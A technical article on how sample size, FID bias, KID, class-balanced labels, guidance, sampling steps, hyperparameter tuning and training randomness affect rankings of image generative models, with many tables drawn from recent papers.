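The number of samples needed to rank two models correctly depends on the true gap between them and the difference in their biases. Suppose each model's score has a bias of $K/N$, and one model is truly better by $g$ but has a $K$ that is larger by $\Delta K$. On average, its rival appears to win only if $\Delta K / N$ is greater than $g$, which means that $N$ is smaller than $\Delta K / g$. In the example with 2,048 features, this crossover is at around 65,000 to 80,000 samples. If the true gap were ten times as large, with the same biases, fewer than 10,000 samples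 would be enough for the better model to come out ahead on average.

FID is a consistent estimator, meaning that it approaches the true value as the sample grows, so Lucic and colleagues argue instead that comparisons with large samples are sound. They are right, but how large the sample must be depends on the gap between the models' scores. Their study used 10,000 images per evaluation. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, their best GAN scored 30.0 and the next best 38.9. The bias they measured between two sets of real CelebA photographs was 2.27, so a difference in bias is unlikely to explain the 8.9-point gap. On CIFAR-10, the top two GANs scored 55.2 and 55.8, and the bias for real photographs was 5.19, so a modest difference in bias could have decided their order. Neither had a clear lead anyway, because their scores varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 2.3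 and 0.9.

### What equal sample sizes fix

The simplest precaution is to generate the same number of images from every model. In 2019, Chong and Forsyth noted that some papers used 50,000 images and others 10,000. Chen and colleagues describe 50,000 as the standard in 2026, and their experiments show how much a mismatch would matter today. They generated 550,000 images from each of seven ImageNet models, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. They used 300,000 of each model's images to estimate its FID with the bias removed, then measured how much the ordinary FID from smaller samples differed from that estimate.

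| Generated images | Average error of ordinary FID | Standard deviation across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.13 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.06 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

A model scored with 10,000 images therefore gets an FID about 3 points worse than it would with 50,000. That difference is larger than the entire FID of many recent ImageNet models, so copying a score computed with a different sample size can easily reverse a ranking.

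When every model gets 50,000 images, most of the bias cancels out in comparisons between models, but it still makes up a large part of the scores. For a small version of the diffusion model EDM2, refined with a method called DDO, the published FID on 64-pixel ImageNet is 0.97, and Chen and colleagues estimate that it would be 0.33 without the bias. The corrected scores still rank their models in the same order as the published ones at each of the three image resolutions they tested.

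Those published scores came from the models' own papers, so sample size isn't the only difference between the protocols. StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, has a published FID of 1.51 at 64 pixels and a corrected one of 1.94. Finite samples raise FID, so correcting for sample size alone should have lowered the score.

The bias that doesn't cancel between two models matters only when their scores are very close. With a standard deviation of 0.027 across models, the biases of two models would typically differ by about 0.04, and some of that is sampling noise. A difference of this size could reverse the 0.02 lead that REPA-E had over RAE with random class labels, but not a lead of 0.2. However, this estimate comes from only seven models, and a new kind of generator could have an unusual bias. Drawing exactly 50 images per class also changes the bias, as the next section discusses.

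With features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, Chen and colleagues found an average error of 0.23 at 50,000 images, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across models. This error is smaller than with Inception features, but its standard deviation is more than a quarter of its average, so using equal sample sizes cancels less of it. With DINOv2 features, the average error was 6.9 and the standard deviation 0.24, on scores that ranged from about 40 to 211.

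Researchers in medical imaging often can't use 50,000 images, because they don't have enough real ones to compare with. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of scores for synthetic tissue images, notes that the bias depends on the model and controls for it by matching sample sizes. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares image quality between patient groups, some with fewer than 100 images. Cutting a group's sample from 600 images to 50 raised its FID by a median of 29%. Without a correction, the rarest groups would appear to get the worst images just because they have fewer samples.

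### Why no formula removes the bias exactly

Bińkowski and colleagues used an argument about mixtures of two generators to prove that no corrected FID can be right on average at every sample size.

Suppose each of $n$ images is drawn independently from one of two generators, the second with probability $\alpha$ and the first otherwise, and a formula turns the $n$ images into a score. The average score is the sum of the average scores for every possible combination of sources, each weighted by that combination's probability. Each probability is a product of $n$ factors, each either $\alpha$ or $1-\alpha$, so the average score is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $n$.

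The true FID isn't a polynomial in $\alpha$. If the first and second generators have equal means on some feature and variances of 1 and 4, the mixture has a variance of $1 + 3\alpha$. FID contains the standard deviation, $\sqrt{1 + 3\alpha}$, which no polynomial can match for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Any formula that estimates FID from $n$ samples is therefore wrong on average for at least some mixtures, however large $n$ is. The proof doesn't rule out making this bias very small, which Chong and Forsyth set out to do.

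### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

If FID is linear in $1/N$, one can estimate its value for an infinite sample by extending the line to $1/N = 0$. Chong and Forsyth generate one pool of 50,000 images and choose 15 sample sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000. They compute FID for a random subset of each size, fit a line to the 15 scores and take its value at $1/N = 0$. To test the method, they use 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions come close to the measured values.

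Going from 50,000 to 100,000 samples halves the bias, so subtracting the 50,000-sample score from twice the 100,000-sample score cancels it. For the artificial models with 2,048 features, this gives 2 × 1128.0 − 1133.7 = 1122.3 and 2 × 1126.4 − 1136.2 = 1116.6. Both results are within 2 points of the true distances and in the right order.

The calculation needs no extra images and takes seconds. *ArtFID* (2022), which proposes a score for programs that repaint photographs in the style of an artwork, adopted the extrapolated version of FID and found it slightly better than the ordinary one. But ordinary FID is still the usual choice for image generators.

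Extrapolation assumes that the terms beyond $1/N$ are negligible, and Chen and colleagues constructed a case where they aren't. It had 5,000 normally distributed features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5. Ordinary FID averaged 37.9, and the straight-line extrapolation averaged −9.1, which is impossible for a distance. The standard deviations were about 0.03 or less, so the error bars again didn't reveal how far off the estimates were. Adding a $1/N^2$ term to the fit brought the average to 6.9.

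On the seven ImageNet models, straight-line extrapolation from 50,000 images cut the average error from 0.63 to 0.14. But the errors varied more between models, with a standard deviation of 0.047 compared with 0.027 for ordinary FID, and only differences between these errors can change the models' ranking. The results therefore support using extrapolation to estimate a model's true FID, but they don't show that it ranks models better than ordinary FID does with the same number of samples.

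Chen and colleagues propose two newer estimators. One fits a curve and gives more weight to the less noisy scores. With only 10,000 images, its error was 0.14, about the same as that of straight-line extrapolation with 50,000. The other, Relative Taylor Debiasing, estimates the higher terms of the expansion directly. It was the most accurate method at 50,000 images, with an error of 0.08. But at 10,000 its error was over 100, because it starts from a rough covariance estimate that becomes unreliable in small samples.

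### KID measures a different distance

The Kernel Inception Distance avoids the problem by replacing FID's formula. It starts from a similarity between two images with feature vectors $x$ and $y$ of length $d$:

$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac{x \cdot y}{d} + 1\right)^3$$

KID is the average similarity between pairs of generated images, plus the average similarity between pairs of real images, minus twice the average similarity between a generated image and a real one. If both sets of images come from the same distribution, these terms cancel on average.

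KID is unbiased for two reasons. It only averages over pairs of images and adds or subtracts those averages, whereas FID's bias comes from applying a curved function, such as a square root, to an average. KID also excludes pairs of an image with itself, which would inflate the similarity within each set. An individual estimate can be negative, because the estimates for a perfect generator must average zero.

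In Bińkowski and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, KID was essentially zero with 2,000 photographs, while FID was still large. The CompDiff researchers got a similar result with medical images. Small samples raised FID by 29% but changed KID by an average of 0.5% or less. *M3-Score* (2026), which proposes a set of measures for synthetic radiology images, describes KID as far more reliable than FID at the sample sizes typical of medicine.

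KID estimates can still be noisy, and Chong and Forsyth suggest that this is why few papers had adopted it. For one GAN trained on photographs of bedrooms, Bińkowski and colleagues report a KID of 0.028 with a standard deviation of 0.002, or 7%, and an FID of 31.95 with a standard deviation of 0.28, or less than 1%. These percentages exaggerate how much noisier KID is, because they computed KID on 1,000 images at a time and FID on 25,000. They used small batches for KID because it compares every pair of images, so the computation grows with the square of the sample size. To reduce the noise, they averaged KID over 100 batches.

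An unbiased score can still put two models in the wrong order in a single test, but repeated tests will show how uncertain the order is. KID may also rank models differently from FID even with unlimited samples, because it depends on the skewness of the features as well as their means and variances. In Bińkowski and colleagues' results for eight GANs trained on bedroom images, though, the two scores gave the same ranking. The closest pair was 3.3 FID points apart.

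## How do generation settings tilt a comparison of image models?

Class labels, guidance and sampling steps all change the images themselves, so new metric code can't undo a mismatch in any of them.

### Why balanced labels lower FID

When an evaluator draws 50,000 ImageNet labels at random, the number of images per class varies around 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. This imbalance adds to the difference from the real images that FID measures, even though it comes from the evaluator's draw. Class-balanced sampling removes this source of error.

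Suppose two equally common classes have averages of 0 and 4 on some feature, and the images within each class have a variance of 1. Each class average is 2 away from the overall mean, so the whole set has a variance of 1 + 2² = 5. If 100 images are generated with random labels, the sample mean has an expected squared error of 5/100 = 0.05. With exactly 50 images from each class, only the variation within classes contributes, and the error falls to 1/100 = 0.01.

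Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, worked out the corresponding effect for FID. As the previous section explained, FID from $N$ images is too high by about $K/N$. They derived a formula for $K$ under each way of choosing labels and estimated both values for a released version of LlamaGen, an autoregressive image generator. $K$ was 34,131 with random labels and 28,652 with balanced ones. At 50,000 images, the difference in FID is

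$$\frac{34{,}131 - 28{,}652}{50{,}000} = \frac{5{,}479}{50{,}000} \approx 0.11$$

About 99% of this difference comes from errors in the covariance, and the error in the mean adds only about 0.001. The total bias is 0.68 with random labels and 0.57 with balanced ones. Chen and colleagues measured an average bias of 0.63 across seven ImageNet models, which falls between these two values.

The 0.11 is a prediction, but Kubaty and colleagues also tested the formula on smaller samples, using random and balanced subsets of 10,000 images from the same pool of 50,000. The formula predicted that the random subsets would score 0.438 worse than the balanced ones, and they scored 0.458 worse. The effect also depends on the classes, and is only about 0.03 for a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 50,000 images.

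### The same models with both kinds of labels

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* re-evaluates five models, but one score is missing. REPA is a version of SiT trained to align its internal features with those of a pretrained image network, and DDT is a related model with a separate decoder.

| FID on ImageNet, 256 pixels | No guidance, random labels | No guidance, balanced labels | Guidance, random labels | Guidance, balanced labels |
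|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 8.61 | 8.54 | 2.06 | 1.95 |
| REPA | 5.90 | 5.78 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| DDT | not reported | 6.27 | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| REPA-E | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| RAE | 1.60 | 1.51 | 1.28 | 1.13 |

Balancing lowered every score by 0.07 to 0.15. Without guidance, the four models with both scores stayed in the same order. With guidance, the only change in order was the swap between REPA-E and RAE described in the first section.

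For SiT and REPA-E, some setting other than the labels may also have changed between the columns. Their random-label scores are the published ones, while Zheng and colleagues generated new images for the balanced scores. With guidance, SiT's Inception Score fell from 270.3 to 259.5 and REPA-E's from 314.9 to 304.0. Balanced labels shouldn't cause that drop, because the Inception Score is higher when the labels are more varied, and without guidance it hardly moved for any model. That possibility is another reason not to read much into the swap at the top.

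An effect of 0.11 is about 1% of SiT's unguided score, but large compared with the gaps between the best models. The seven lowest guided FIDs in the paper's main table for 256-pixel images are 1.13, 1.15, 1.24, 1.26, 1.29, 1.35 and 1.38. Each is less than 0.11 from the next. REPA is fifth with 1.29, but its random-label score of 1.42 would put it behind the next two models.

At 512 pixels, RAE's FID of 1.13 is 0.12 better than EDM2's, the previous best. RAE's score uses balanced labels, but *AlphaFlow* (Zhang, Siarohin and colleagues, 2025) reports that EDM2's developers use random ones. Zheng and colleagues don't name EDM2 among the models they re-evaluated. If they copied its score, the labels alone could account for most of RAE's lead.

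### Do DINOv2 features avoid the problem?

Zhang and colleagues developed α-Flow, a flow model that generates an image in one or two steps, and compared it with MeanFlow, an earlier model of the same kind. They report that balanced labels lower FID by up to 10%. At two steps, balanced labels lowered MeanFlow's FID from 2.46 to 2.26, α-Flow's from 2.34 to 2.16, and a further-trained α-Flow's from 2.15 to 1.95.

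Zhang and colleagues also computed FD-DINOv2, which uses the same distance as FID but takes its features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. At one step, balancing lowered it by only 0.8% to 1.6% across the three models. At two steps, MeanFlow's score fell from 108.7 to 106.1, or 2.4%. They describe FD-DINOv2 as barely affected and cite this as a reason to use it instead of FID.

Percentage changes make FD-DINOv2 look more robust than it is for close comparisons, because its values are much further from zero. A ranking depends on the size of the shift relative to the gap between models. With random labels at two steps, α-Flow leads MeanFlow by 3.0 points on FD-DINOv2, and balancing only MeanFlow's labels would remove 2.6 points of that lead. In FID, the same mismatch would reverse the order, with 2.26 for MeanFlow against 2.34 for α-Flow. At one step, the FD-DINOv2 gap is 21.2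 points and the label effect on MeanFlow is 3.0, so a mismatch would have little effect on the comparison.

The two-step FIDs also drop by 0.18 to 0.20, nearly twice the 0.11 estimated for LlamaGen, so no single correction converts every random-label score into a balanced-label one.

### Tables that mix the two conventions

A mismatch in labels can make a new model look worse as well as better. FACM, another few-step model, has a published two-step score of 2.07 with balanced labels. The further-trained α-Flow looks worse than FACM if its random-label score of 2.15 is used, but its balanced-label score of 1.95 is better. Zhang and colleagues put the balanced scores in a separate column so readers can make the right comparison.

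The distinction between balanced and random labels is easily lost when scores are copied into another paper's table. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models (AFM) trained with a discriminator, like a GAN, but built to follow a fixed path from noise to image. The paper evaluates AFM with balanced labels, and its table of few-step models lists α-Flow at 2.16 and MeanFlow at 2.20. The 2.16 is α-Flow's balanced-label score, but Zhang and colleagues list MeanFlow's 2.20 among the random-label scores. With random labels, α-Flow scores 2.34, which is worse than this version of MeanFlow, which trained for about four times as long.

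The mismatch may also affect AFM's rank relative to MeanFlow. AFM's two-step model has an FID of 2.11, ahead of MeanFlow's 2.20. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels for their own copy of MeanFlow, which they had trained for less time, its FID fell by 0.20. A similar drop would take the published MeanFlow model to about 2.00, ahead of AFM. Neither paper reports that score, so the order of the two models under balanced labels is unknown.

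Even researchers who know about the problem can mix balanced and random-label scores in one table. In their main table, Zheng and colleagues use balanced scores for REPA and REPA-E but a random-label score of 2.06 for SiT.

### Guidance is a tuning choice

In Zheng and colleagues' table, guidance raises SiT's precision from 0.68 to 0.82 and lowers its recall from 0.67 to 0.59, which means more realism but less variety. Many images don't look real enough when guidance is too low, and the set lacks variety when it is too high, so FID tends to fall to a minimum and then rise as guidance increases. The guidance factor that gives the lowest FID can differ between models.

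Suppose model A does best at a factor of 1.5 and model B at 1.8.

| Guidance factor | FID of model A (invented) | FID of model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.26 |
| 1.8 | 2.36 | 1.90 |

With each model at its best setting, B leads by 0.10. But if A's developers tune the guidance factor for A and then run B at the same factor of 1.5, A appears to win by 0.26. Using one factor for both models favours the model it was tuned for, even though it looks fair.

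Lin and colleagues tried 12 combinations of guidance strength and timing for their largest one-step model. The FIDs ranged from 2.36 to 2.52 and averaged 2.46, so choosing the best setting lowered the FID by 0.10 compared with the average, about as much as balancing the labels did. A baseline run only at its default setting would miss such a gain. Recomputing a baseline without a proper search can therefore be less fair than copying its published score, which at least includes whatever tuning its developers did.

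Kubaty and colleagues nearly found a reversal of this kind. They trained three copies of the same LlamaGen network on each of two versions of the codes that represent its training images, one produced by the standard method and the other by their new method, RecaP. They then measured FD-DINOv2, where lower is better.

| FD-DINOv2, average of three training runs | Standard codes | RecaP codes |
|---|---|---|
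| Guidance 2.0 | 327.7 | 299.9 |
| Guidance 2.5 | 274.4 | 257.6 |

RecaP is better at both guidance settings. But someone who ran the standard model at 2.5 and RecaP at 2.0 would compare 274.4 with 299.9 and reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers originally planned to choose guidance separately for each run using FID, which gave 2.0 for RecaP and 2.5 for some of the standard runs. The FD-DINOv2 comparison was inconclusive at those settings, and the researchers added the comparisons at equal guidance afterwards. Tuning each model on one metric can therefore make a comparison on another metric unequal.

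The gain from RecaP also depended on the guidance factor. RecaP lowered FID by 13% to 19% at factors up to 2.0, but at 2.5 to 3.0 the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs.

### Models that trade places when guidance is added

Even when models are tuned equally, their ranking can depend on guidance, because some models gain much more from it than others. With balanced labels and no guidance, REPA scores 5.78 and DDT scores 6.27, where lower is better. With guidance, DDT leads with 1.26 to REPA's 1.29. That gap is small enough that retraining the models could close it, so the safest reading is that guidance turns a clear lead for REPA into a near tie.

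The change is much larger between SiT and the one-step AFM. In Lin and colleagues' tables, AFM beats SiT 3.98 to 8.30 without guidance, but SiT beats AFM 2.06 to 2.38 with guidance. Labels can't explain this reversal. AFM's scores use balanced labels and SiT's guided score uses random ones, and using balanced labels for both would widen SiT's guided lead from 0.32 to 0.43. However, SiT needs 250 steps, with two predictions at each, to get its guided score.

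Lin and colleagues suggest that flow models often produce unrealistic images without guidance because their training minimises a squared error, which doesn't measure whether an image looks plausible. AFM's discriminator already pushes its generator away from implausible images, so guidance has less to correct. The unguided table is therefore better for comparing the training methods themselves, while the guided table is more relevant to someone who wants the best images.

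"With guidance" can also mean different things. SiT and REPA use classifier-free guidance, but RAE's best score uses AutoGuidance, which steers the model away from the predictions of a weaker model. AFM learns from a separate classifier during training, and MeanFlow and α-Flow also build guidance into their training. The guidance strength of the published AFM and α-Flow models is fixed in their weights, so an evaluator would have to retrain them to look for a better value.

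Published tables can disagree about whether a score used guidance. Zheng and colleagues list an FID of 1.92 for VAR, an autoregressive model, as unguided, while Lin and colleagues list it as guided. Both tables give an Inception Score of 323.1, so the two entries almost certainly describe the same run. No other unguided model in Zheng and colleagues' table has an Inception Score above 243, which suggests that the run did use guidance. A labelling mistake may be the only reason their table shows VAR beating MAR, another autoregressive model, without guidance (1.92 against 2.35) but losing to it with guidance (1.73 against 1.55).

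### Sampling steps

MFM beat iDDM at 8 steps and lost to it at 50, as the first section described. Rankings can also reverse between one step and two. Zhang and colleagues trained small models with several schedules for moving from an easier training objective to MeanFlow's. A schedule that switched early in training gave an FD-DINOv2 of 860.3 at one step, worse than plain MeanFlow's 844.1. At two steps it was better, with 826.9 against 836.3. These gaps are only 1% to 2%, and the table has no error bars, so they are weak evidence about which schedule is better.

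The larger models seem to show a clearer reversal in ranking between one and two steps, but much of it could come from how the labels were drawn. After extra training, α-Flow beats MeanFlow on FD-DINOv2 at one step, by 148.4 to 165.7, but loses at two steps, by 96.8 to 93.4. The labels differ again, because Zhang and colleagues drew them uniformly at random for α-Flow and in proportion to ImageNet's actual class sizes for MeanFlow. They note that drawing labels in proportion to class size generally gives lower FIDs. The two-step gap is 3.4 points, and balancing the labels had changed an earlier MeanFlow score by 2.6.

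Two evaluators can also use the same number of steps differently. With two steps, ODE sampling moves part of the way from noise to image and then continues from there. Consistency sampling jumps straight to a finished image, adds some noise back and jumps again. The evaluator also has to choose the noise level between the two steps.

Zhang and colleagues found that ODE sampling worked better for their copy of MeanFlow and consistency sampling worked better for α-Flow. Their main comparison used consistency sampling for both, and α-Flow led with a score of 2.34 to MeanFlow's 2.46 (lower is better). With the best sampling method and noise level for each model, the scores were 2.28 and 2.39. α-Flow's lead shrank only from 0.12 to 0.11, so the choice of sampling method hardly affected this comparison.

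Some models use a different network for each number of steps. Lin and colleagues trained separate versions of AFM for one, two and four steps, with guided FIDs of 2.38, 2.11 and 2.02. They found that a single network trained for any number of steps performed worse. Their results show how well AFM performs when the number of steps is chosen before training, while α-Flow's one-step and two-step scores come from the same weights.

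## How much of a reported gap comes from tuning, checkpoint choice and luck?

Matching the metric code, sample size and generation settings allows a fair comparison of two trained models, but not of the methods behind them. Each model comes from one training run, and its developers chose which checkpoint to evaluate. They may also have searched thoroughly or hardly at all for good hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step changes the weights). Retraining can show how much of a gap comes from these choices.

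### Seven GANs with the same tuning budget

By 2017, researchers had proposed many variants of the GAN, most of which changed the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Lucic and colleagues compared seven variants and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct images, using nearly the same network architecture for all of them. For each method on each of four datasets, they tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, computed FID every few passes through the training data, and kept the best value from each run. They then retrained the best combination 50 times with different random starting weights and averaged the results, excluding outliers.

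| Average FID and standard deviation | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

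No method was best on every dataset. WGAN GP had the lowest FID of all the methods on CelebA but the highest of the seven GANs on MNIST, so a paper that tested it on only one of these datasets would give a very misleading picture of it.

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beats the non-saturating GAN, which dates from the 2014 paper that introduced GANs. However, in their table, WGAN's average is lower (better) than the non-saturating GAN's on all four datasets. The difference is only 0.1 on MNIST but 13.7 on CelebA, about four times the larger of the two standard deviations. The VAE came last on every dataset, even with equal tuning.

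They also measured how a method's best score depends on its budget, the number of settings tried. For a budget of $k$, they drew $k$ of the method's 100 results at random, took the lowest FID, and averaged it over 5,000 repetitions. The best score improves as the budget grows, so a weaker method with a large budget can beat a stronger one with a small budget.

Suppose 10% of the settings for method A give an FID below 40, but only 5% of those for method B do. With 20 tries each, A has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of getting below 40, and B has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance. But if B's developers try 20 settings for B and only 5 for A, A's chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%, and B will usually look better. Tuning the guidance factor for only one of the models has the same effect.

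Trying 100 random settings favors methods with fewer hyperparameters, because it covers the combinations of two hyperparameters much better than those of five. Lucic and colleagues accept this as fair, since anyone using the method would face the same problem. They also tested a smaller search, using the Fashion-MNIST results to choose narrower ranges and then trying only 50 settings on each dataset. The ranges for the non-saturating GAN carried over well to other datasets, while WGAN was more sensitive to the choice of ranges. For someone with little computing time and a new dataset, that difference could matter more than WGAN's better scores after a full search.

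The study's biggest limitation is that it used a single architecture. Its images were also small, and Lucic and colleagues warn that larger networks on harder datasets might bring out larger differences between methods. Some of the same researchers tested this two years later in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019), which used two architectures and added two datasets of 128-pixel images. They tried 24 hyperparameter settings from the literature and 240 more from an automated search guided by its own earlier results.

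This time spectral normalisation, which rescales the discriminator's weights to limit how sharply its output can change, consistently improved FID across datasets, architectures and loss functions. It also needed less tuning. In one comparison, the gradient penalty, a rival technique, took at least six settings to get an FID below 100, while spectral normalisation got a lower FID with two. The choice of loss function mattered less, but Kurach and colleagues recommend the non-saturating loss as a default. Their results suggest that the earlier study's architecture was too small to show the benefit of techniques for stabilising deeper networks.

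### What counts as an equal budget for newer models?

Equal-budget comparisons of newer generators are rarer because training them costs more. In *On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models*, Berrada, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt five published diffusion models and trained them all the same way. Three had published FIDs for 256-pixel ImageNet images.

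| Architecture | Published FID | FID after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 3.60 | 2.05 |
| DiT | 2.27 | 1.95 |
| mDT-v2 | 1.79 | 2.51 |

DiT is a transformer-based diffusion model, and mDT-v2 builds on it. mDT-v2 ranked first on the copied scores but last after retraining. The two U-Net scores come from different designs, so the clearest comparison is between DiT and mDT-v2. After retraining, DiT's FID is better than mDT-v2's by 0.56, or 22% of mDT-v2's score, which is far more than training luck normally produces.

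The reversal doesn't show which architecture is better. Berrada and colleagues blurred all faces in the training images and trained for 500,000 to 1 million steps. They had also run their preliminary tests of batch size and learning rate on DiT, so the shared recipe may suit DiT better than mDT-v2. They may also have reimplemented a model incorrectly. After rebuilding many GANs, Kurach and colleagues described an "embarrassingly large gap" between good and bad implementations of the same model.

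The size of the baseline can matter as much as its tuning. In super-resolution, which turns a small image into a larger and sharper one, many researchers believed that diffusion models beat GANs. In *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?*, Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual GAN baseline, Real-ESRGAN, has 17 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the diffusion models it is compared with. They trained a GAN and a diffusion model with almost identical networks of more than 600 million parameters on the same 17 million images. They stopped training each model when human viewers had seen no improvement in three successive comparisons of checkpoints.

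Viewers preferred the diffusion model to Real-ESRGAN, the small GAN, about 85% of the time, counting a draw as half a win. They preferred the large GAN to the diffusion model 91% of the time. A comparison with only the small GAN would therefore have credited the diffusion method with an advantage that came from size. When the small images also had blur, noise and similar damage, the large GAN's win rate fell to 66%, and two diffusion systems built on existing image generators beat both new models. Super-resolution requires much less variety than generating images from scratch, so the result may not extend to other tasks. *SupResDiffGAN a new approach for the Super-Resolution task* (2025) also reports that GANs outperform diffusion models of similar size.

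Researchers can also define an equal budget in different ways. *Under the Hood of Tabular Data Generation Models* (Kindji, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2024) tuned five generators of tabular data, such as customer records, on 16 datasets, trying up to 300 settings for each model on each of three splits of every dataset. The diffusion models generally outperformed the others. But when every model had the same amount of processor time for tuning and training together, their lead was no longer statistically significant. Equal time allowed a more thorough search for simpler models, because a single graphics processor could test ten settings of a simple VAE at once but only four of TabSyn, one of the diffusion models.

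In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to compare the two families at equal compute. Unlike an autoregressive model, a diffusion language model starts with hidden words and fills them in, often several at a time. An earlier study had estimated that diffusion models need 16 times as much training compute to predict text as well as autoregressive models. Wang and colleagues trained seven to ten model sizes of each design at each of five compute budgets, then estimated the best score achievable at each budget.

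Using the conventional score, which averages over random orders of filling in the words, Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 17.8, close to the earlier estimate. When they re-scored the same checkpoints using the order in which the models fill in words, the ratio fell to 12.8. More recent diffusion designs lowered it further, to as little as 3.0. The autoregressive models kept their lead throughout, so this re-evaluation shrank the gap without changing the ranking. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate for every design, but they also searched for the best division of layers in the newest diffusion designs, so even this careful comparison didn't tune everything equally.

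The ranking can also depend on how much training the models get. *iFSQ* (2026) trained an autoregressive image generator, LlamaGen, and a diffusion model, DiT, on the same compressed version of the training images. LlamaGen improved faster at first, but DiT overtook it with more training and stayed ahead. A comparison that stopped early would have favoured LlamaGen, even if both models had used the same amount of computation.

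### Training the same model 25 times

Dufour and colleagues trained the 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a medium-sized version of SiT, mentioned in the first section for 400,000 steps each and scored each copy ten times. The standard deviation in FID was 0.44 between copies and 0.14 between repeated scores of the same copy. Although the method never changed, the 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

The copies differ because training uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights, to order the training images, and to generate new noise at every step, which a flow model learns to remove. To separate the effects of these three sources, Dufour and colleagues fixed two of them and varied the third, training 24 or 25 copies each time.

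| What varied between copies | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Initial weights only | 0.294 |
| Order of the images only | 0.221 |

If the sources acted independently, their combined standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{0.336^2 + 0.294^2 + 0.221^2} \approx 0.50$$

The measured value is 0.438, which Dufour and colleagues take as evidence that the effects overlap. But a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs has an uncertainty of about 14%, which is as large as the discrepancy. It is also as large as the difference between the figures for training noise and initial weights, so it isn't certain which of those two contributes more. The experiment does show that all three sources matter, and that fixing only the initial weights would leave most of the variation in place.

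Networks trained with the same random numbers can also differ, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Dufour and colleagues trained 24 more copies with every random number fixed. The copies' weights typically differed by 5% to 6%, but the standard deviation of their FIDs was only 0.047. Image sampling alone would leave a spread of about 0.04 after averaging ten FIDs per copy, so rounding has almost no effect on the score.

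Initial weights that give the best FID in one training run often don't in another. In another test, Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 choices of image order and training noise. The set with the best average FID came first in only 5 of the 15 combinations. Someone who tries ten sets and publishes the best run therefore hasn't found weights that will reliably help anyone else.

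Longer training and larger networks reduce the absolute variation in FID, but they also lower FID itself, so the variation stays similar as a percentage. Dufour and colleagues tracked 19 to 25 copies of each of four sizes of SiT for up to 2 million steps.

| Model | Average FID at 200,000 steps | Coefficient of variation | Average FID at 2 million steps | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
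| SiT-S | 71.2 | 1.06% | 41.1 | 0.74% |
| SiT-B | 46.2 | 1.05% | 23.3 | 1.24% |
| SiT-L | 28.9 | 1.48% | 14.8 | 1.72% |
| SiT-XL | 27.5 | 1.61% | 14.5 | 1.42% |

Across all 76 combinations of size and checkpoint, the coefficient of variation had a median of 1.30% and ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%.

Luck can also make a method appear to train faster. The best run of SiT-XL reached the same FID after 1 million steps as the worst did after 2 million. For the two smaller models, the worst run needed 1.25 times as many steps as the best. These are the extremes of about 20 runs, and two randomly chosen runs would usually be closer. Even so, one run of each method is not enough to support a claim that a new method trains 1.3 times faster.

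Which networks get lucky also depends on the generation settings. Dufour and colleagues searched for the best guidance factor for each combination of network and sampling seed. Each search took about 14 FID computations. This lowered the average FID from 34.7 to 7.4 and the coefficient of variation from 1.26% to 0.67%. But 8 of the 25 networks moved by five places or more in the ranking, so the best network without guidance may not be the best with it.

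Poor tuning can hurt a baseline's score more than an unlucky training run. Dufour and colleagues trained each size of SiT at ten learning rates and compared the results after 100,000 steps. Without guidance, FID was best at the highest rate they tested, which made training fail in 3 of 10 runs for SiT-S and 1 of 10 for SiT-XL. With guidance, somewhat lower rates were best. For SiT-B and SiT-L, choosing the learning rate by unguided FID made the guided FID about 8% to 12% worse than it could have been, which is several times the usual variation between runs.

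How much luck matters also depends on the metric. With DINOv2 features, the variation between retrained copies of a model was 4.8 times the variation between image sets from a single copy, compared with 3.2 times for FID. For recall, generating new images had more effect than retraining, because recall is calculated using neighbourhoods around the generated images, which change with every new set.

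### How large does a gap have to be?

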